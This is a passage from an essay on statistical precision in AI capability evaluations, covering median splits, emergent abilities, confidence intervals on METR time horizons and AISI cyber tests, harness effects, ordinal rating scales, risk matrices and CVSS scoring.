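Cohen calculates that splitting at the median weakens a study about as much as discarding 38% of its cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 with the two classes. The loss grows as the cut moves outwards. At one standard deviation from the mean, the correlation is multiplied by a factor of 0.66, which is equivalent to losing 55% of the cases. That figure may be more accurate for capability thresholds, which developers set so that most models fall below them. Cohen acknowledges that the factors may be 1% to 15% higher in practice, because real data never follow a perfect bell curve.

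Cohen argues that splitting a measurement into levels leaves the original measurement error in place and adds a new error. People sometimes defend a split by saying that a crude measurement should be reported only crudely, which Cohen calls a misconception for this reason.

None of this shows that a verdict on one model is wrong, since nobody estimates a correlation from a single case. The cost falls on whoever later tries to learn from a series of verdicts. A regulator with 50 models on file, each marked only as above or below the median, would know about as much about the link between scores and harm as one with actual scores for 31. (Replacing an expert's "7%" with "low" discards information in the same way.)

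Doctors have long reduced measurements to levels, such as when they label patients as having high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) warn in *Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression* that this makes patients just either side of a cut look very different when they are nearly the same, and hides large differences within each class. They add that a split also hides any curve in the relationship between the measurement and the outcome.

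A trial of a liver disease drug in 207 patients illustrates the loss. The two treatment groups happened to differ in bilirubin, a substance in the blood that strongly predicts survival in this disease, so the analysts had to correct for it. The table gives the estimated death rate on the drug relative to placebo, so a lower figure means a more effective drug.

| How the analysts corrected for bilirubin | Relative death rate | p-value |
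|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Four groups | 0.67 | 0.046 |
| Eight groups | 0.58 | 0.009 |
| Exact values, straight-line relationship | 0.61 | 0.015 |

With two groups, the correction moved the estimate only about a third of the way from 0.83 to 0.61, the figure that the exact values gave. With eight groups, the estimate was close to 0.61. Altman and Royston (2006) say in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Four weren't quite enough in this trial, which Royston and colleagues call a rather extreme example. Still, most of the loss comes from having only two groups, so a developer that reports five levels loses far less information than one that reports a yes or no.

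Researchers still often reduce continuous measurements to categories, despite warnings against it. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a review of 118 studies, found that 67 had categorized at least one continuous measurement, 56 of them without giving a reason.

### Lost warning

Reducing scores to levels also hides how quickly a developer's successive models are approaching a threshold. Suppose that three models in a row score 12%, 48% and 52% on a set of attack tasks, and that the threshold is 50%. The score rises by 36 percentage points from the first model to the second and by only 4 from the second to the third, but the published verdicts are "below", "below" and "above". Anyone who sees only these verdicts will think that nothing happened between the first two models and that something important happened between the last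 two.

With the numbers, the developer and everyone who relies on it would have been warned one model in advance. That warning matters a good deal when safeguards take time to build, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. Adding one more level would recover most of it. With an alert line at 25%, the verdicts would be "below", "alert" and "above", which is the idea behind Google's alert thresholds.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI did not apply a 50% threshold, but doing so would have put GPT-5.4 in the same class as GPT-5.5, which scored 19 points higher, and in a different class from Opus 4.7, which scored less than 4 points lower.

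### Steady progress that looks sudden

A test that gives credit only for complete success can also lose information before anyone sets a threshold. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. Its chance of completing the attack is then its chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole attack | Average steps completed before the first failure |
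|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 7.6 |

The model's success rate at each step rises modestly, while its score for the whole attack rises more than fivefold. Earlier progress is almost invisible in that score, because the whole attack succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts at 0.50 per step and about once in 35 at 0.70. A small test can hide even more of the progress. Even at 0.80 per step, there is roughly a one in three chance that ten attempts will all fail and the evaluator will record a zero.

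This argument became well known through a dispute over "emergent abilities", a term that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022 for skills that are absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Safety researchers worried that a dangerous skill might also appear without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an answer that matched the target exactly, and the other only when the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

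Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. The jump became a smooth rise when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. Adding many more problems under the strict rule showed that the smaller models also performed above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by giving credit only for several correct answers in a row. Their formula, like the ten-step example, treats the parts of an answer as independent, an assumption they acknowledge is false. They also state that real emergent abilities may exist.

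Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on two multiple-choice exams began to rise only once a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain point. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer.

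*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total rise in scores by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5. This is below the cut-off for emergence, so reducing the continuous score to "emergent" or "not emergent" hides the kind of jump the formula was meant to detect.

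Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits neither side's view. They trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two clusters were still there when the models were scored on a continuous scale.

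For a skill of this kind, a yes or no describes an individual model quite well. The chance that a training run will produce the skill changes smoothly, but a developer that trains one large model at each size can't observe that chance. Zhao and colleagues worked with small models and with partly reset versions of larger ones, so it isn't clear how often dangerous capabilities behave this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

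Finer scores are still better for spotting early signs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which continuous scores made results on five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing power. Such scores require knowing the right answer and the probability the model gives it. A cyberattack with many possible routes rarely has a single right answer, so the practical substitute is to count completed steps.

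AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Under a pass-or-fail rule, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts.

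### The case for levels

One clear advantage of levels is that they match the action, which is also discrete. A company releases a model or holds it back, much as a doctor prescribes a drug or doesn't. Royston and colleagues accept that medical decisions need categories, but they advise keeping every measurement continuous, combining the measurements into a risk score, and cutting that score into groups at the last step. When they did this for the liver patients, they obtained four groups whose three-year survival chances ranged from about 25% to 90%. The need for a decision therefore justifies cutting the score at the end, but not cutting each test result beforehand or withholding the score once the decision is made. Preparation for a decision also comes in degrees, and a developer at 48% has reason to start work that a developer at 12% can postpone.

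A better argument is that harm may require every step, just as a burglar may have to open all ten locks to get anything. In Irregular's risk assessment, a model poses a given threat only if it has every capability in at least one sufficient combination. A model that can only write deceptive emails therefore doesn't pose the threat of attacking large corporate networks on its own. Cohen also concedes that a split can strengthen a correlation when the true relationship is a step, although he thinks it is better to model the step directly from the full data.

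Here an average over steps can mislead more than a pass-or-fail score. Suppose a model has a 99% chance at nine of the ten steps and a 5% chance at the last. Its average is 90%, the same as in the middle row of the ten-step table, but it completes the whole attack less than 5% of the time, compared with 35% in that row. If its successor reaches 60% on the difficult step, the average rises only to 95%, while complete attacks become twelve times as common. This jump is real, and network defenders need to know about it.

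But the argument holds only if nobody helps the model. An expert who can get past the one difficult step makes the first model a dangerous tool, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show this. A model can also score zero because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which is about industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators should report both the rate of complete success and the steps where attempts end, since each makes up for a weakness in the other.

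Levels can also be fixed in advance, which lets outsiders check whether a developer has followed its own rule. Medical statistics provides good evidence that fixing cut points in advance matters. When no effect exists, researchers who try many cut points and keep the most impressive one will still find an effect 25% to 50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%, according to Royston and colleagues. In the liver data, the "best" age for separating old from young patients was 45 in a simple analysis and 65 after correction for other factors. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, which otherwise warns against splitting, distinguishes such improvised cuts from established ones like the test scores the US armed forces use for enlistment.

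The benefit comes from settling the rule early, though, and a developer could also commit in advance to a method for calculating and publishing a number. No one can check a level unless it has a measurable boundary, as the 12-task rule does. OpenAI's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" doesn't set a measurable boundary, so an outsider can dispute that verdict but can't recompute it.

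Readers remember levels and can act on them without doing any calculation. *Polychotomization of continuous variables in regression models*, a medical statistics paper, makes this case for simple risk tables, which doctors can use at the bedside and which, with repeated use, give them an intuitive feel for a disease. This works best when each level has a concrete meaning. Irregular describes a Medium challenge as one that an experienced security researcher can solve, which many people will find easier to picture than a score of 5.4 or a "Level 3" with no description. But readers will remember "below the threshold" long after they have forgotten how far below, so a developer that publishes the level should print the score next to it.

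## When does a precise number claim more than the evidence supports?

Printing the score next to the level restores detail that the level removed, but it can also suggest detail that the test never captured. An evaluator who repeated the invented hacking test with 20 new tasks of the same kind could easily get 50% or 80% instead of 65%. Treating 65% as clearly better than 60% is therefore false precision, a finer distinction than the evidence supports.

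### Too few tasks

The 20 tasks stand in for a much larger set of similar attacks, and the evaluator wants the model's success rate on that larger set. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. If the model solves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the limits of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

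where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For 13 of 20, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. That covers three of the developer's five levels, and the 12-task threshold lies inside it.

Adding tasks helps slowly, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. A margin of 5 points either side of 65% would take about 350 tasks. Some real tests are smaller than the invented one, such as the simulated network attack that Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and its newer version in 6 of 10. The intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about one time in eight. (The newer version also did better on the institute's other simulation, so a real improvement is still the likelier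 explanation.)

These calculations treat every result as independent, but results on related tasks aren't. Suppose the 20 tasks come in five groups of four, each built around one kind of software flaw. A model that can exploit the flaw will tend to solve all four. Statisticians allow for this by replacing $n$ with a smaller effective number, $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$, where $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 20 tasks provide only as much information as 8 independent ones, and the interval widens to 33% to 88%.

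Repeated attempts at the same task can also make a score look more precise than it is. Eight runs of each task would give 160 results, and treating them as independent would narrow the interval to 57% to 72%. But running a task again mostly reproduces the first result. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems in METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either always succeeded or always failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

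METR's intervals allow for both problems. Its program draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the success curve to each random draw and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing by family matters a good deal because METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families.

Claims of very high reliability need the most data. In a January note on the limitations of its metric, METR (2026) estimated that finding a model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to contain mistakes. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

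### One model, two setups

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so only with a special adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each situation, stores its notes and carries out its moves, so adding puzzles would not close it.

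The gap was even larger for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). OpenAI had already identified a likely reason. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long session to fit in its memory. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

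Constantin's title goes too far, since the harness can't solve puzzles by itself. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is more relevant to danger, because a capable attacker would also give the model a good memory. Neither score is definitive, and a decimal place on either doesn't matter when the choice of harness changes the result by 30 points or more.

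Smaller choices, such as how a question is worded, also matter. Benchmark writers usually phrase each question only one way, and Jo and Wilson note that the same few people tend to write all the questions, so any quirk of style affects the whole test. In their experiments, Jo and Wilson used several phrasings of each question and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, much as METR resamples task families.

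### Running out of difficult tasks

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Despite the words "at least", the true value could still be below 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5. The estimate had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure properly, and METR added a warning to its results page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

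To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, very few of them long and none over 30 hours. Above 30 hours, the estimate's upper limit depends on extrapolating the fitted curve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Her reasons were that long tasks were scarce and that their human completion times were more often guesses.

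| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

All three intervals contain 10 hours, but that doesn't mean the models could be equally good. They attempted the same tasks, so a lucky choice of tasks would have helped them all. METR's January note says this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise. Even so, the note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

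METR had expanded its task suite at the start of the year, but in its February progress report it already described the new version as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to make. Having two skilled people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours in total, and some attempts would fail.

The November update added harder tasks, which gave the 27-hour figure for public models. The update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also included some work that no program can grade, and its full title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers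 found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. These judgments can probably support only a rough verbal rating, and turning it into a figure like 48% would add no information.

### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that its model includes. METR's interval, which often extends by a factor of about two in each direction, reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. It treats the human time for each task, the shape of the success curve and the focus on software as fixed. METR tested changes to some of these assumptions in a March post (METR, 2026), as did a pseudonymous data analyst in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

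| Assumption outside METR's interval | Effect of changing it on the 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The success curve has one particular shape | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR, March |
| Human times are exact | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR, March |
| Failed human attempts don't count | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| The tasks are mostly software | 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use | METR, January |

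The human times are less certain than a horizon stated in hours and minutes implies. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR could not get valid timings.

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve puts success on very easy tasks near 100%, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower slope moves the horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, toward longer tasks.

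METR found that estimates from reasonable alternative analyses generally stayed within its intervals, partly because the intervals are so wide. For example, using only its private tasks lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, still above the lower limit of 5.3 hours. But when Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve, the estimates for some older systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. Even a carefully calculated, openly published interval can therefore be too narrow.

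These problems affect the trend less than the individual numbers. An error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't change how long the horizon takes to double. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in human times could multiply or divide horizons by 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested. A developer can reasonably use METR's data to plan for rapid progress, but should be much more careful about using it to decide whether one model's horizon has passed, say, 10 hours.

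### Same results, different numbers

Even with unlimited tasks, the number would depend on what we take the score to mean. Suppose that in another version of the hacking test, 13 tasks require only finding a flaw and 7 also require evading a defender. An AI model solves all of the first group and none of the second. A plain average gives 65%. A skill model, which estimates each skill separately, shows nearly complete mastery of finding flaws and almost none of evasion. Both descriptions are correct, but a bank with a good security team would draw very different conclusions from each.

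Jo and Wilson found a similar effect in real data. They fitted two skill models to the same set of answers. The simpler one could account for poor results on a film-recommendation task only by giving a low estimate of social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as an additional skill, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Rankings of the AI models were generally consistent between plain averages and item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. Rankings may therefore depend less on the choice of theory than numerical scores do.

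Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis raises the same issue for time horizons. They estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also calculated a general ability score for each system. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore measure ability well but be less reliable as literal numbers of hours.

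Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale. If so, scores may give only a ranking, in which case extra decimal places add nothing and fewer calculations are valid.

### How many steps does a fine scale have?

The hacking test has 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, but far fewer that an evaluator can tell apart. If two models each attempt a separate set of 20 independent tasks and score near the middle, their scores must differ by about 6 tasks, or 30 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The necessary gap is smaller near 0% and 100%. Over the whole range, an evaluator can distinguish about five steps, which happens to be the number of levels the developer uses. With 350 tasks, an evaluator could distinguish about 21 steps. Giving both models the same tasks also usually makes smaller differences detectable.

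In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a fine scale against human judgment, though for content safety rather than dangerous capabilities. They trained models to rate images, requests and replies for harmful content on both a five-level scale and a 0-to-100 scale. Five people then compared 600 pairs of items, with the option to call a tie.

| Gap between the two scores | People agreed with the order | People saw a tie | People reversed the order |
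|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When the gap between scores was under 5 points and people saw a difference, they agreed with the scores only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement became strong at a gap of around 15 points. If people can confirm differences only in steps of 15, a 100-point scale has about seven usable steps, not many more than the five levels. Wang and colleagues caution against reading much into very small differences.

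Some of the extra digits come from the way the score is calculated. The model assigns a probability to each of the five levels, and the probability-weighted average is rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An item given a 100% probability of being at level 3 scores 50, and so does one given a 50% probability each of being at level 1 and level 5. The intermediate values partly reflect uncertainty in the model's probabilities, so they aren't purely a finer measurement of harm.

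But the five levels were too coarse for some purposes. In a separate check of 500 pairs from the same level, people judged the risk to be equal in only 67.6%. Some of the differences they reported were surely noise, but some were probably real differences that the levels hid. The experiment supports a scale somewhat finer than five steps and much coarser than 100. It doesn't establish how many meaningful steps a hacking or deception score has. An evaluator could run the same kind of experiment to find out, asking specialists to compare pairs of transcripts and checking how far apart two scores must be before the specialists rank the transcripts in the same order as the scores.

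### Intervals or rounding

Rounding a score to a level can still leave it falsely precise. Suppose a model solves 13 of 20 tasks, and its developer publishes only "Level 3" because 65% sounds too exact. Level 3 means 12 to 14 solved tasks, or 60% to 70%, while the evidence allows anything from 43% to 82%. Rounding also hides how uncertain the result is. A model that solves 130 of 200 tasks is also at Level 3, though its interval is only 58% to 71%. Publishing the interval avoids false precision by showing readers the range that the evidence supports.

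Meaningless digits are worth dropping. "4 hours 49 minutes" implies accuracy to within minutes, but the estimate's interval is more than 18 hours wide. In METR's January note, the author, who helped create the metric, admitted having "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra's "about five hours" for the same model is easier to remember and loses no meaningful information.

Readers often drop the interval from an estimate. METR writes in its note that many people overstate the precision of its measurements, even though it publishes the error bars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Newsroom America gave only "a factor of two". Test conditions get left out too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*,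 gives the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening paragraph without mentioning the harness.

These are examples and one insider's impression rather than experiments, so they don't show how often officials or executives ignore a range, or whether they make worse decisions when they do. They also aren't a reason to prefer levels, because someone who forgets the interval around 65% can look it up, which they couldn't do if they had received only "Level 3".

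A headline could lead with the range, such as "between 5 and 66 hours, most likely about 12", so that a journalist who shortens it has to remove the uncertainty deliberately. For a dangerous capability, the upper end deserves particular attention, because underestimating the capability is the worse mistake. Someone planning safeguards for Mythos Preview should have asked what a model with a 55-hour horizon could do, while remembering that the figure was so high partly because METR had run out of long tasks.

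## Can ratings be averaged, added or multiplied?

Evaluators usually average a judge model's ratings from 1 to 10, which treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. People make a similar assumption when they add ratings of different qualities or multiply a likelihood level by a severity level. This assumption can determine which of two models looks more dangerous.

### Averages that depend on the labels

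Suppose reviewers rate three conversations with each of two models on a five-level scale, where 5 is the most harmful. Model A gets 1, 1 and 5, and Model B gets 2, 3 and 3. The averages are 2.33 and 2.67, so B looks worse. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5, A's average rises to 4 while B's stays the same, and A looks worse, although the reviewers' judgments haven't changed. Both numberings keep the levels in order, so choosing between the averages requires a further decision about how much worse a conversation at the top level is than one at level 3.

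Sometimes the numbering doesn't affect which model has the higher average. To check, the evaluator works out what share of each model's ratings are at or above each level. If one model's share is at least as large as the other's at every level, its average can't be lower under any numbering that preserves the order. A and B don't meet this condition. All of B's ratings are 2 or higher, compared with a third of A's, but a third of A's ratings reach 5 and none of B's do.

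The median (the middle rating) stays at the same level when the levels are renumbered. It is 1 for A and 3 for B, but A's 5 has no effect on it, and that rating may be for the conversation that matters most. The maximum also stays at the same level and ranks A first, but a single mistaken rating can determine it. Reporting the share of ratings at each level avoids both problems and takes up one line of a table.

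Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, cite earlier work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced can distort or even reverse an estimated effect. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. The distortion is probably small when most ratings fall in the middle of the scale, but tests for dangerous behaviour look for rare extremes, where the numbers assigned to the ratings matter most.

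### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Many organisations number both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Suppose each step up on either scale is a tenfold increase. A threat with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But the first threat is a tenth as likely and a hundred times as damaging, so its expected loss is ten times as large. Adding the levels ranks the two correctly, at 6 and 5, because levels with tenfold steps work like logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. The correct operation depends on the spacing of the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

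Other matrices label each cell with a colour or a word instead of a number. Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this has limits too. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "high" if both values are in the upper half, "low" if both are in the lower half, and "medium" otherwise. A risk of 0.41 (0.9 × 0.45) is then rated medium, while a smaller risk of 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51) is rated high.

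Cox required only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Even this weak condition rules out many designs. A high cell can't share an edge with a low cell, because points just either side of the edge have almost the same value of one quantity but can differ in the other, so some points in the low cell have a larger product than some in the high cell. Nor can a high cell lie in the lowest row or column, since those cells contain risks close to zero. The two-by-two matrix above meets Cox's condition, because no low risk exceeds 0.25 and no high risk falls below it. The matrix still rates a risk of 0.26 above one of 0.41, which the condition allows because it doesn't compare medium risks with high ones.

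The errors are worse when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which is probably true of AI misuse. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 has a size of 0.14 and is rated low, while a risk with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 has a size of only 0.035 and is rated medium. Under this assumption, every risk that the matrix rates medium is smaller than every risk it rates low. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, since a coin toss would do better.

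*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, attributes the inconsistency to arbitrary boundaries between categories, but moving the boundaries doesn't remove it, because lines of equal risk are curves and the cells are rectangles. The post also quotes the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard, who found such scoring methods in some part of most large organisations. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a US military standard that ranks fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. It proposes returning to quantities, using a tool based on attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attack could succeed.

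That remedy needs probabilities, and for a new AI capability there may be none reliable enough to multiply. Cox's argument also assumes that a risk's true size is its expected loss, but a government that fears one catastrophe more than many small accidents with the same total damage could reasonably rank some risks differently. Workshop participants may also learn more from arguing about where a threat belongs on the grid than from its final colour. These points still don't justify using the colours to choose between two threats when one is more likely and the other more severe.

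### A score built from multiple-choice answers

Computer security has more than twenty years of experience with turning ratings into a number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw in software a severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or needs physical access to the machine. Each answer has a fixed weight. If the damage stays within the part of the system that contains the flaw, the formula is

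$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)],$$
$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U.$$

Here $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four weights reflect how close the attacker must get ($V$), how complex the attack is ($X$), what access rights it requires ($P$) and whether a user has to cooperate ($U$). A flaw with no impact scores 0. For any other flaw, the score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

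A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, with no access rights and no help from a user, has an exploitability score of 3.9. If the flaw exposes all the machine's secrets and does nothing else, its overall score is 7.5. If it only shuts the machine down, its overall score is also 7.5. A law firm would usually worry more about the first and a hospital about the second, but the weights make them equal for everyone.

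dotat.at, a personal website, counts 2,592 possible combinations of answers and only 101 possible scores, so about 26 combinations share each score on average. They are spread unevenly, with more in the middle than at the ends. A reader can't work back from 7.5 to the answers, although the standard also has a short code that records them.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) dates from 2004. In *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Mell and Scarfone scored a large set of flaws with it and found it useful but in need of changes. The CVSS-SIG, the group that developed version 2, had government statisticians review the formulas. The group's list of problems included rounding, scores that bunched together and too few high scores. Spreading the scores out makes the scale look better, but it doesn't show that a flaw rated 8 is any fixed amount worse than one rated 6.

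According to the official *User Guide*, the payment-card industry adopted the system in September 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their computers had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Version 3.0 became an international standard in 2016. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a ranking. Experts compared groups of answer combinations, and the developers converted the order into scores. A ranking is a sounder starting point because people can judge order directly, but the scores still have a decimal place.

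In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues object that the designers of the CVSS formula turned ordered answers into numerical weights without justifying the method. They also object to organisations treating severity as risk, because a severe flaw in a program that a company doesn't run poses no risk to that company. TechTarget reported this second objection when the group first made its case, in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

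Users don't answer the questions consistently either. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found inconsistent answers even for very common types of flaw. When 59 users later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings, and a one-decimal score doesn't show this variation.

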